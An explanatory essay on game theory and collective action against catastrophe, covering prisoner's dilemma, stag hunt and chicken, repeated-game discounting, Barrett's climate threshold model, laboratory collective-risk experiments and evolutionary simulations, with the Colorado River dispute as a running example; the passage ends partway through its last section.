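# Collective action in the face of catastrophe: holding out for better terms or changing the incentives

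## The basic games, repeated play and the value of the future

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain from a joint effort, but each would gain even more by leaving the effort to the others. Many shared dangers have this form, including climate change, overfishing and the spread of disease. The basic models of these problems come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists have applied the models to treaties, especially climate treaties, and tested them in laboratory experiments where groups play for real money.

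Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Holding out means refusing an acceptable agreement now in the hope of better terms later. The two are easy to confuse because both look like inaction, but a party that holds out may be willing to contribute and object only to the amount.

The Colorado River is a current example. Seven US states share it, 35 million people rely on it, and it is shrinking. In the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck put its natural flow over the last seven years 32% below the twentieth-century average. The states' rules for sharing the water expired in 2026, and their negotiators had failed for years to agree on new ones. Cohen (2025), in *Colorado River Deadlines & Incentives*, described the talks after the states had missed another deadline. Each negotiator protected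 one state's share, litigation funds were growing, and some parties seemed to expect more from a court than from a deal. "Both sides have attorneys who assure their clients of victory," he wrote, but they cannot both be right, and a court ruling would not add water to the river.

Cohen proposed changing the incentives for states that hold out for better terms in the face of such a danger. Under his plan, the federal government would announce, credibly and in advance, what it would do if the states did not act. If the downstream states (Arizona, California and Nevada) refused to give up their legal claim to demand more water from upstream, the government would cut their deliveries to the legal minimum whenever the reservoirs were less than 75% full. Upstream states that refused to reduce their use when reserves ran low would lose water stored in federal reservoirs in their own territory. Cohen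 also expected the threat to give negotiators political cover, because a governor who compromises under federal pressure is harder to accuse of surrender.

A threat of this general kind has since failed to produce a deal on the Colorado River. In June 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree (Myskow, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, 2026). The old agreements expired on October 1 (Winslow, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*, 2026). Two weeks later Arizona joined a lawsuit against the federal plan, alleging that its cuts to the downstream states would devastate Arizona's economy (Myskow, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*, 2026). It is hard to know how much to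 conclude from this. The threat came late, a plan whose cuts fall mainly downstream gives the upstream states little reason to make concessions to avoid it, and the ability to sue gives a party another way to hold out.

### Three small games

Game theorists simplify such disputes to two players with two options each and write the results as a table. In the tables below, each cell lists the payoff to the player who chooses the row, then the payoff to the player who chooses the column. Higher numbers are better.

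The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gains by confessing, whether or not the other confesses.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
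|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for the temptation to defect alone, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, even if all of them would gain by changing together.

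Temptation blocks cooperation here, and with many players it becomes the temptation to free-ride. Barfuss (2025), in *Strategic Interactions*, has students play a climate version in which cutting emissions costs a player 250 euros and saves every player, including the one who pays, 100 euros in damage. A player who cuts emissions is therefore 150 euros worse off than if they had not, whatever the others do. In a group of ten, everyone ends up with 750 euros if all ten cut and with nothing if nobody does, while a single polluter among nine who cut gets 900. This conflict exists whenever contributing costs more than the contributor's own benefit but less than the benefit to the whole group. Adding players makes the second condition easier to meet, which is one reason global problems so often take this form.

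In the stag hunt the obstacle is mistrust. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, and a safe one. A hunter who thinks the partner will turn up with probability p expects 4p from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is the better choice only if p exceeds three quarters. Larger groups need more trust. Suppose ten parties must all do their part and one defector ruins the result, as a single polluter can spoil a lake. If the payoffs are the same and the parties decide independently, each must be about 97% sure of each of the other nine.

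Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The numbers below follow Barfuss's ranking of the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Chicken | Other gives in | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Stand firm** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player most wants the other side to give in, but would rather give in than crash. The game has two equilibria in which one player yields and the other does not, and the players disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random. If the numbers measure amounts and not just ranks, each stands firm half the time. Giving in and standing firm then both bring 1.5 on average, so neither player has reason to change, and they crash one time in four. Sensible players can therefore regularly end in disaster, even when both know exactly how bad it is.

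The Colorado River dispute looks most like chicken, since every state loses if the reservoirs run dry and each would prefer that another state make the cuts. But real disputes mix the games. PBS's *Why Colorado River negotiations stalled and how they could restart* lists hardened positions and degraded trust among its reasons for doubting that a mediator could still help, and degraded trust is a problem of the stag hunt.

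The remedy depends on which game the parties are in. Good information and a few reassuring first steps may be enough in a stag hunt, but they don't reduce the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. There the parties have to change the payoffs, rules, timing or membership so that a different choice becomes each party's best one. Suppose a player who cooperates can impose a penalty of 3 on a partner who defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 for mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Cooperation is now stable once it starts, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because no cooperator is left to impose the penalty. Barfuss describes this conversion as a common way out of a social dilemma. A sharp threshold for disaster can have a similar effect.

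### Repeated play and retaliation

Parties that will meet again can also make their future cooperation conditional on cooperation now. How much this helps depends on how much they value later payoffs. The discount rate r measures how much less a party values a payoff for each round it is delayed. The discount factor, δ = 1/(1 + r), is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A rate of 10% gives a factor of about 0.91, and a rate of 100% gives 0.5.

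Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without end, and both follow a rule of permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating receives R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects receives T once and then P in every later round, which is worth

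T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating, and the bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which make the condition δ ≥ 2/4 = 0.5. At 0.5, cooperating and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. In *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) also gets 0.5, from payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, and concludes that only extremely impatient players would be much tempted to cheat.

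That conclusion depends on how long a round lasts. If cheating goes unnoticed or unanswered for ten years, the ten-year discount factor applies, which is about 0.51 at an annual discount rate of 7% and 0.39 at 10%. Ordinary discount rates can then make the agreement fail.

The threat is believable in one sense, because once each player expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is the best reply. But a single mistake, or a misreading of an innocent act, ends cooperation for good. Punishment also hurts the punisher, so both players would gain by agreeing to forget the offence, and a player who expects to be forgiven has less to fear from defecting. Rasmusen points out that in games with three or more players, the others need some way to punish a defector without punishing themselves, and a country that answers its neighbour's pollution with more pollution of its own harms everybody.

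A high enough discount factor does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour between constant defection and full cooperation. Repetition makes good outcomes possible but does not determine which of them the parties will settle on, so they have something to bargain about.

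### A known last round

All this assumes there is always a next round. David Hume described what goes wrong when there isn't one, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, one's today and the other's tomorrow. If the second farmer helps today, the first will have no reason to return the favour once his harvest is in. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their crops.

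Game theorists call this reasoning "backward induction", and it applies to a game of any known length. In a prisoner's dilemma played for twenty rounds, both players defect in round 20 because no later rounds depend on what they do. In round 19 they know that both will defect in round 20 anyway, so the threat of defection then doesn't deter them, and they defect in round 19 as well. The same argument applies to round 18, and so on back to the first. It holds at any discount rate, so even very patient players defect in every round.

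A game with an uncertain ending need not unravel if it has the same chance of continuing after every round, because players never reach a round that they know to be the last. The chance of continuing then works like a discount factor. If a next-round payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now and the next round takes place with probability 0.9, the combined factor is 0.81, above the 0.5 that the example requires. Rasmusen contrasts this with a game that will stop at some unknown time *before a fixed date*. That game unravels like one of known length, because the time remaining shrinks towards zero.

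People do not behave as backward induction predicts. In long games of fixed length they cooperate about as much as in games of indefinite length, except in the last few rounds. Flood and Dresher's two subjects, who played a hundred rounds, did not settle into constant defection either, and John Nash commented at the time that nobody could be expected to reason back through so many moves. Besides shared knowledge of when the game ends, the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt can be enough to restore cooperation until close to the end, because if one player thinks the other might be someone who returns favours, it is worth continuing to cooperate. Backward induction is therefore a poor forecast of the early rounds of a long game, though it is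 a better guide to what happens when the end is near and everyone can see it.

### Adding up the future

The shadow of the future is the weight that expected later dealings have in a present decision, and it is long when the discount rate is low. One way to measure it is to add up everything that depends on the decision. The cumulative incentive is the total stake of a choice, counting every later period that the choice affects. If a choice brings an advantage of 1 a year for ever, starting a year from now, the total is

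1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/r.

At a discount rate of 10% the advantage is worth 10, and at 2% it is worth 50, because a fund of 50 that earns 2% can pay out 1 every year without running down. The rate also changes when the value arises. The first twenty years contribute 8.5 of the 10 at a rate of 10%, but only about 16 of the 50 at 2%. At the lower rate, two thirds of the value therefore lies more than twenty years away, when many of the people who made the choice will have left office or died.

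A deal is easier to keep when the future losses from cheating have a larger present value. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. Those losses have a present value of 20 at a discount rate of 10% and 100 at 2%.

The same sum also makes a better deal more worth waiting for, and Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) builds a model of negotiation between states around that effect. Suppose a party gets 1 a year without an agreement and 3 a year under the terms now on offer, and hopes for terms that would bring it 4. It loses 2 by holding out for one year, at any discount rate. Success would bring an extra 1 in every year after that, worth 10 to an impatient party with a discount rate of 10% and 50 to a patient one with a rate of 2%. If the original terms will still be available when the year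 is up, holding out is worthwhile for the impatient party only if the chance that the other side will give in is above 20%, and for the patient one if it is above 4%.

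## How a known threshold for disaster changes the choice to contribute

In Barfuss's climate game, damage grows steadily with emissions, and cutting emissions always costs a player more than it saves that player. Some other dangers come suddenly. A fish stock can withstand heavy catches until it falls below the number it needs to recover, and a drug can keep working until heavy use lets resistant germs take over. Economists call the level at which the outcome changes abruptly a threshold. Near a threshold, one party's contribution can decide whether everybody suffers a disaster, which gives that party a much stronger reason to contribute.

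### A treaty model with a catastrophe in it

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a threshold to the standard economic model of a climate treaty. There are N identical countries. Country i cuts its emissions by qᵢ, and all the cuts together come to Q. If Q reaches the threshold T, country i's payoff is

bQ − cqᵢ²/2,

and if Q falls short of T, the payoff is

bQ − cqᵢ²/2 − X.

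Here b is the gradual damage each country avoids for each unit of cuts made anywhere. The cost term grows with the square of the country's own cuts, so each further unit costs more than the last. X is what each country loses in the catastrophe.

Barrett's worked example has 20 countries, b = c = 1 and a threshold of 600. Ignoring the catastrophe, a country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further unit would cost it more than the 1 it saves itself. If the countries acted together, they would count the benefit to all 20 and cut 20 units each, for a payoff of 400 − 200 = 200 each. Reaching the threshold takes 30 units each and gives each a payoff of 600 − 450 = 150. This is 50 less per country, so the group should avoid the catastrophe if X is at least 50.

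An individual country faces a different sum. Suppose the other 19 each cut 30. A country that does its part gets 150. If it cuts only 1 unit instead, total cuts are 571 and its payoff is 571 − 0.5 − X = 570.5 − X. Doing its part is the better choice only if X is at least 420.5. In general, avoiding the catastrophe is best for the group when

X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − bN/c)²,

and it is an equilibrium when

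X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)².

The two conditions differ because the group counts the gradual benefit of each cut to all N countries, while a single country counts only the benefit to itself. If cuts only prevented the catastrophe (b = 0), both conditions would require an X of 450.

When X lies between 50 and 420.5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each prefers not to do its part even knowing that the catastrophe will then happen. A treaty does little to help. The largest stable agreement has three members, which each cut 3 units instead of 1. This raises total cuts from 20 to 26, compared with the 600 needed to prevent the catastrophe.

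When X is above 420.5, the problem becomes a larger version of the stag hunt. No country gains by cutting less than 30 units if the rest cut 30. Doing almost nothing is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects the others to cut 1 unit each would have to cut 581 by itself to avert the catastrophe, which is worthwhile only if X exceeds 168,200. The countries need a way to settle on the better equilibrium, such as a treaty that assigns each of them 30 units. Once they expect one another to comply, the treaty needs no further penalty, because the prospect of catastrophe is enough to deter each country from cutting less.

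The choice to contribute therefore depends on how large X is compared with the cost of avoiding it. Barrett defines X to include all the consequences of crossing the threshold, even very late ones, so its size varies with the discount rate. He cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by 2 to 7 metres over 300 to more than 1,000 years. Suppose a catastrophe costs a country 1 unit a year for ever, starting after a century. That loss has a present value of about 7 units at a discount rate of 2%, and less than 0.001 at 10%. The same physical threshold can therefore give patient countries a strong reason to contribute and impatient ones almost none.

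### The collective-risk dilemma

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a laboratory game with a threshold. They gave each of six students €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others, and then saw what everyone had given. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance. Nobody got a contribution back in either case. Researchers call this a collective-risk dilemma. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results along with those of later versions.

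| Risk of loss if the group misses €120 | Fair sharer keeps, if the group succeeds | Expected from giving nothing, if the group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10%, the groups that failed made no mistake, because paying for safety would have left them poorer on average. At 50%, a player who is certain that the others will pay their share only breaks even by paying too. The failures at 90% are puzzling because success was worth five times as much as inaction, yet half the groups narrowly missed the target. A near miss is about the worst way to fail, since a player who has paid €20 and then faces a 90% chance of losing the other €20 can expect to keep €2, compared with €4 if nobody had given anything.

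Mistrust is one explanation, although contributing requires little trust at this level of risk. If a player had to make the whole decision at once, paying €20 would be worthwhile as long as the others were at least 11% likely to do their part. A second difficulty is that the players can divide the €120 in many ways. If two players refuse to give anything, the other four can still save the group by paying €30 each, and they should, because each then keeps €10 instead of an expected €4. The two who refused keep €40 each. This is also an equilibrium, so the game has some of the conflict found in chicken, and a player can hope to do well by holding out.

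Barrett attributes the failures mainly to the ban on communication. An experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, supports this explanation. The risk of disaster was only 50%, and the computer made the first three rounds of contributions on the players' behalf. Letting players announce non-binding pledges raised the success rate from 50% to 70% when the computer had taken equal contributions from everyone, and from 20% to 60% when it had taken all the contributions from half the players.

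Barrett also argues that a treaty could make holding out unprofitable. If one of the six players stays outside, the other five can contribute a total of €84, leaving a gap of €36. The outsider keeps €4 if it fills the gap and expects €4 on average if it refuses, and Barrett assumes that it fills the gap. Each member then keeps €23.20, while the outsider would have kept €20 by joining. This works only if the members can commit to their €84 first, which Barrett justifies by the legal principle that treaties bind those who sign them. If the outsider instead credibly commits first to paying nothing, the other five do best to pay €24 each and cover the whole target.

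### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

Real thresholds are seldom known exactly. In Barrett's model, the effect of uncertainty depends heavily on which quantity is uncertain. If countries know the threshold but not the size of the loss, they can use the average loss for X and the analysis still holds, provided they are risk-neutral. They still prevent the catastrophe if their cuts total 600, but not if they total 599.

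If the threshold could be anywhere between 590 and 610, with equal probability, the countries can be completely safe only by cutting 610, or 30.5 each. The last unit then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 1/20, instead of preventing it outright. That unit costs the country making the cut about 30.5 and brings it 1 in reduced gradual damage plus X/20, so the cut is worth making only if X is at least 590. If the range is 550 to 650, X must be at least 3,150. For the group as a whole, the loss that would justify complete safety rises only from 50 to 55 for the narrow range and to 78 for the wide one. (Barrett's table requires far larger losses before complete safety is an equilibrium, 8,703 and 9,923, but those figures do not seem to follow from his payoffs.) By either calculation, a little uncertainty greatly weakens each country's reason to contribute, while hardly changing what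 the countries should do together. A range with definite ends is also a favourable case, because countries can at least aim for the top of it.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions on 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1 for a joint project. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, which represented the benefit of reducing gradual damage. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. When the threshold was 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips and cost €6. Before deciding, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. Ten groups played each of the game's four versions.

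Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster when both the threshold and the loss were known. All ten avoided it when the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group suffered the disaster, whether or not the loss was known. The average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77 when only the threshold became uncertain.

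Students facing an uncertain threshold proposed larger totals than students who knew the threshold (166 chips on average, against 152) and pledged slightly more, but 82% of them then gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. Two of these groups still failed despite having every reason to cooperate, each because one student gave far less than promised.

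The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty would make contributing unprofitable. An expensive chip costs €1 and directly returns €0.05 to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of W chips, the chip also reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/W. Buying it pays as long as W is no more than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran three new versions with ranges above and below that limit and compared them with two of the 2012 versions.

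| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |

In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain of safety still had a 30% to 80% chance of it. Every group in the next two versions failed outright. Ten groups per version is a small sample, but the change occurs where the theory predicts. The theory is less accurate about the amounts, since it predicts that players past that point will give nothing, and they gave a good deal. Their contributions did not prevent disaster, because 117 chips fall short of the minimum of 140 needed.

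Groups can cooperate despite wide uncertainty about a threshold if the disaster is bad enough compared with the cost of preventing it. The line of 15.8 chips comes from a loss of €15 and a price of €1. With a loss of €150, the line would be at 158 chips, and the widest range in the table would be well inside it. The result therefore doesn't mean that scientists must always locate a threshold to within about 10%.

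A climate threshold might also become clearer as the world approaches it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people playing a ten-round game like Milinski's in groups of six. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided disaster 90% of the time, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had an average chance of 42%. Other groups began with that same range and received a surprise warning after the fifth round. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not help (38%). One that narrowed it to $108–132 raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the chance of avoiding disaster was 61%. With only ten groups, though, the difference from 42% could easily be luck. Two of those ten groups gave the $132 needed to be certain of safety, which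 was $2 more per player than a fair share of $120.

The 42% chance of avoiding disaster looks better than the complete failures of 2012. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less harm in a repeated game, but the ranges of possible thresholds may explain more of the difference. Their range started at zero, so every dollar contributed improved the chance of avoiding disaster, and the average of $101 gave a 42% chance. In the 2012 game, the first 100 chips did not improve the chance at all, and most groups never reached 100.

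Whether a sharp threshold helps also depends on how demanding it is. *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) reports a computer simulation in which players on a grid copied more successful neighbours. The risk of disaster either stayed high until a group met its target or fell gradually as the group approached it. A sharp drop in risk produced more cooperation when the target was moderate. When nearly everyone had to contribute, a more gradual decline worked better, because with a sharp threshold a group that just missed the target fared as badly as one that had not tried, so its contributors had no success for others to copy.

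### Risk, group size and the problem of getting started

Simulations of this kind belong to evolutionary game theory. It models a large population in which strategies that earn more become more common, and it does not assume that players work out their best choice. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco applied it to the collective-risk dilemma in 2011 and found that cooperation does best when the risk is high and the groups are small.

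The reason lies in how often one contribution makes the difference. Suppose groups form at random, and a group is safe if at least M of its N members each give up a fraction c of their wealth. Otherwise everyone loses their wealth with probability r. A contribution changes the outcome only when exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. If that happens with probability p, contributing pays when

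r × p > c.

When contributing costs 10% and groups of six need three contributors, the probability p peaks at 0.35, when 40% of the population contributes. If the risk is below 29%, contributors therefore always earn less than free-riders and die out. At a risk of 90%, they earn more as long as they make up between 13% and 72% of the population. Within that range they spread until they reach about 72%, where they coexist with free-riders, but below 13% they disappear. In groups of sixty that need thirty contributors, p peaks at about 0.10, and contributors die out unless the risk is about 97% or more.

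*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which applies a similar model to cooperation over artificial intelligence, also finds that groups succeed only when the risk multiplied by the size of the loss is large compared with the cost, and that smaller groups do better. In these models, each group faces its own disaster and can prevent it alone. All countries share one atmosphere, so the result does not imply that the world should replace one large climate agreement with many small ones. It applies more directly to a shared lake, or to a few large emitters whose cuts would be enough by themselves.

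Several models from 2026 relax the assumption that the risk is fixed and known. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies protection that works only when enough members pay for it, such as a disease-surveillance network that needs a minimum number of countries. Each free-rider raises the group's risk of disaster. Ordinary contributors pay into a common pool, and protectors pay extra for a safeguard that also covers free-riders. If one protector cannot activate the safeguard alone, making it more effective does not help the first protectors survive among free-riders, because they pay for protection that never activates.

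Once protectors are common enough, the safeguard's effectiveness starts to matter. In the paper's main example, with groups of five and a quorum of two, protectors and free-riders can coexist in the long run if the safeguard removes at least 53% of the risk. The minimum rises to 66% with a quorum of three and 83% with a quorum of four. With a quorum of two and a safeguard that removes 90% of the risk, the population can end up with only ordinary contributors, only free-riders, or about equal numbers of protectors and free-riders, depending on its starting mix. Research that improves the safeguard therefore cannot replace assembling enough founding members to turn it on.

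In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the risk of disaster, the cost of cooperating and the number of cooperators all affect one another. Cooperation can then last even when the risk is low, if the cost of cooperating has also become low. In simpler models, by contrast, removing the danger would also remove the reason to contribute. But universal free-riding, with high risk and high costs, is always a possible outcome. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) adds players who pay to find out how high the risk is and cooperate only if it exceeds the level they tolerate. Cooperation is higher when this information costs little and the players tolerate little risk.

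### From students to states

The players in these games were students, not governments. They could lose at most the money the experimenters had given them, and they had no reason to doubt what they were told about the threshold. A government has to believe its scientists, persuade its voters and trust that other governments believe theirs. But it can also negotiate for years, sign binding treaties and hire people to check compliance, which the students could not do. It is not obvious which way the laboratory results are biased.

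Hurlstone and colleagues point out that countries at the Paris climate conference pledged less than their common goal requires, much as players in the experiments do when a threshold is uncertain. This fits the experiments but doesn't confirm them, because ordinary free-riding would produce the same pattern even if there were no threshold. The experiments are better evidence about why a shared fear of catastrophe might fail to change behaviour than about how much of the actual shortfall is due to uncertainty about the threshold.

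Countries also differ in how much they stand to lose. In an experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 88% of groups reached the target when all players had equal wealth and faced equal risk, according to Hurlstone and colleagues. With two rich and four poor players, the figure was 75% when the rich faced the greater risk and 13% when the poor did. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022), Merhej, Melo and colleagues simulated players who learn from experience. When some faced a higher risk and others a lower one, with the average unchanged, total contributions fell because the low-risk players cut back by more than the high-risk players added. The average loss from a disaster can therefore be a poor guide to whether a group will prevent it, and it matters more whether those who can afford to contribute are among those in danger.

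Another difference is that states negotiate through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play the collective-risk game for them, with a new vote after each game. Voters favoured selfish representatives, who consistently gave less than a fair share, and fairer players made up most of the shortfall. Holding out benefited both the representatives and the people who had elected them.

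Cohen described similar incentives among the negotiators on the Colorado River. Their states know the threshold for disaster well enough, because anyone can read the level of a reservoir, although nobody can predict next winter's snowfall. Knowing the threshold can help the parties work out roughly how much water they must save in total, but not who should save it, and a party that expects the others to step in before the reservoirs run dry can still gain by waiting.

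## How expecting the end weakens cooperation

The groups in the threshold games could always save themselves by contributing enough, but people cannot prevent some disasters. For example, two farmers who share a well cannot stop the volcano above them from erupting, and in any year an eruption could destroy their farms and end their cooperation.

The hazard is the chance per period that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe is avertable if its probability depends on what the parties do. A hazard that nobody can affect weakens cooperation, but the parties can have a reason to cooperate if defecting raises the hazard.

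### A danger that nobody can affect

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each year a catastrophe ends the game and all later payoffs with probability h. As in any game with an uncertain ending, the chance of continuing, here 1 − h, multiplies the discount factor. Permanent retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation only if

δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For players with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, and cooperation can survive a hazard of up to about 47% a year. If mutual defection yields 2.8 instead of 1, the right-hand side rises to 0.91 and the highest tolerable hazard falls to about 4%. Retaliation then lowers a cheat's payoff by only 0.2 a year, so it has to last more than ten years to cancel the immediate gain of 2, and it does little to deter players who doubt that they have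 that long.

It makes no difference here how terrible the catastrophe is. If it also cost each player 1,000, that loss would come with the same probability whether they cooperated or not. In Barrett's treaty model the size of the loss was decisive, because the countries could prevent it. (An unavoidable hazard also reduces the value of holding out, since the better terms may come too late to matter.)

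### When defection brings the end closer

Now suppose that the hazard is 1% in a year when both players cooperate and higher in a year when either defects. Suppose also that neither player ever retaliates, so only the danger can discourage defecting. Cooperation brings each player 3 a year, and each year counts for 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94 as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth about 50.

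Defecting once gains a player 2 but increases the risk of losing a future worth 50 next year, or about 48 today. Since 2 is 4.2% of 48, defection is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.2 percentage points to the year's hazard. If the hazard is 10% even when both players cooperate, the 50 falls to about 21 and the threshold rises to 10.2 points. Many dangers are probably partly unavoidable and partly dependent on what the players do. The unavoidable part reduces the value of the future they could protect, which weakens the reason to cooperate that the other part gives them.

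Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a race with the same tension. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a common disaster, and the risk grows with the gap between capability and safety. Fudenberg and Koh first consider equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current situation. When the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' running payoffs are low, both firms race in every such equilibrium. At intermediate values both racing and pacing are possible, and at high values only pacing is possible.

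Greater danger therefore helps cooperation in this model, and so do greater profits, because a more profitable firm has more to lose. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if each firm can hide its capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, much as slow detection makes cheating more profitable in the ordinary repeated game.

*Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025) contains a related theorem about losses such as a sovereign default or the permanent exhaustion of a resource. If a safe action is always available, and every unsafe action carries at least some minimum chance of failure, then a large enough penalty for failure makes all the unsafe actions unprofitable. The necessary penalty depends on the most a party can gain in one period by taking too much, that minimum chance of failure, and the discount factor. The penalty can be smaller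 when overuse is more likely to cause failure. But if a party can take a little more at almost no added risk, the penalty needed to stop it may be enormous, and a series of such small steps can still lead to ruin.

### A world that can collapse

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) combines these elements in a stochastic game, a repeated game whose conditions change partly by chance and partly in response to what the players do. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) works through a two-player version.

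While the environment is prosperous, each year taken alone is a prisoner's dilemma between two players. Each can contribute 5 to a common pool, which grows by a fifth before they split it equally. If both contribute, each gains 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 2 and the other gains 3. If neither contributes, both get 0.

The players' choices also affect what happens next:

| Current state | What the players do | Chance of changing state within a year |
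|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | Both cooperate | 0 |
| Prosperous | One defects | 1% chance of collapse |
| Prosperous | Both defect | 2% chance of collapse |
| Degraded | Anything | 0.01% chance of recovery |

The 2% reflects an estimate that the world, on its present course, has about 50 years left to avert a climate collapse. The 0.01% means that recovery takes 10,000 years on average. Every player gets m in the year of the collapse and in each year of the degraded state, whatever anyone does. The players respond only to the state of the environment, not to one another's past choices, so nobody can retaliate or make an agreement.

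Barfuss derives formulas for the values of m at which the players' incentives change. With his numbers, they give these results:

| Discount factor (yearly discount rate) | Cooperating pays if the other player cooperates when m is below | Cooperating pays even if the other defects when m is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (5.3%) | −8.9 | −13.7 |
| 0.98 (2.0%) | −3.0 | −7.9 |
| 0.99 (1.0%) | −1.0 | −5.9 |
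| 0.999 (0.1%) | 0.8 | −4.2 |

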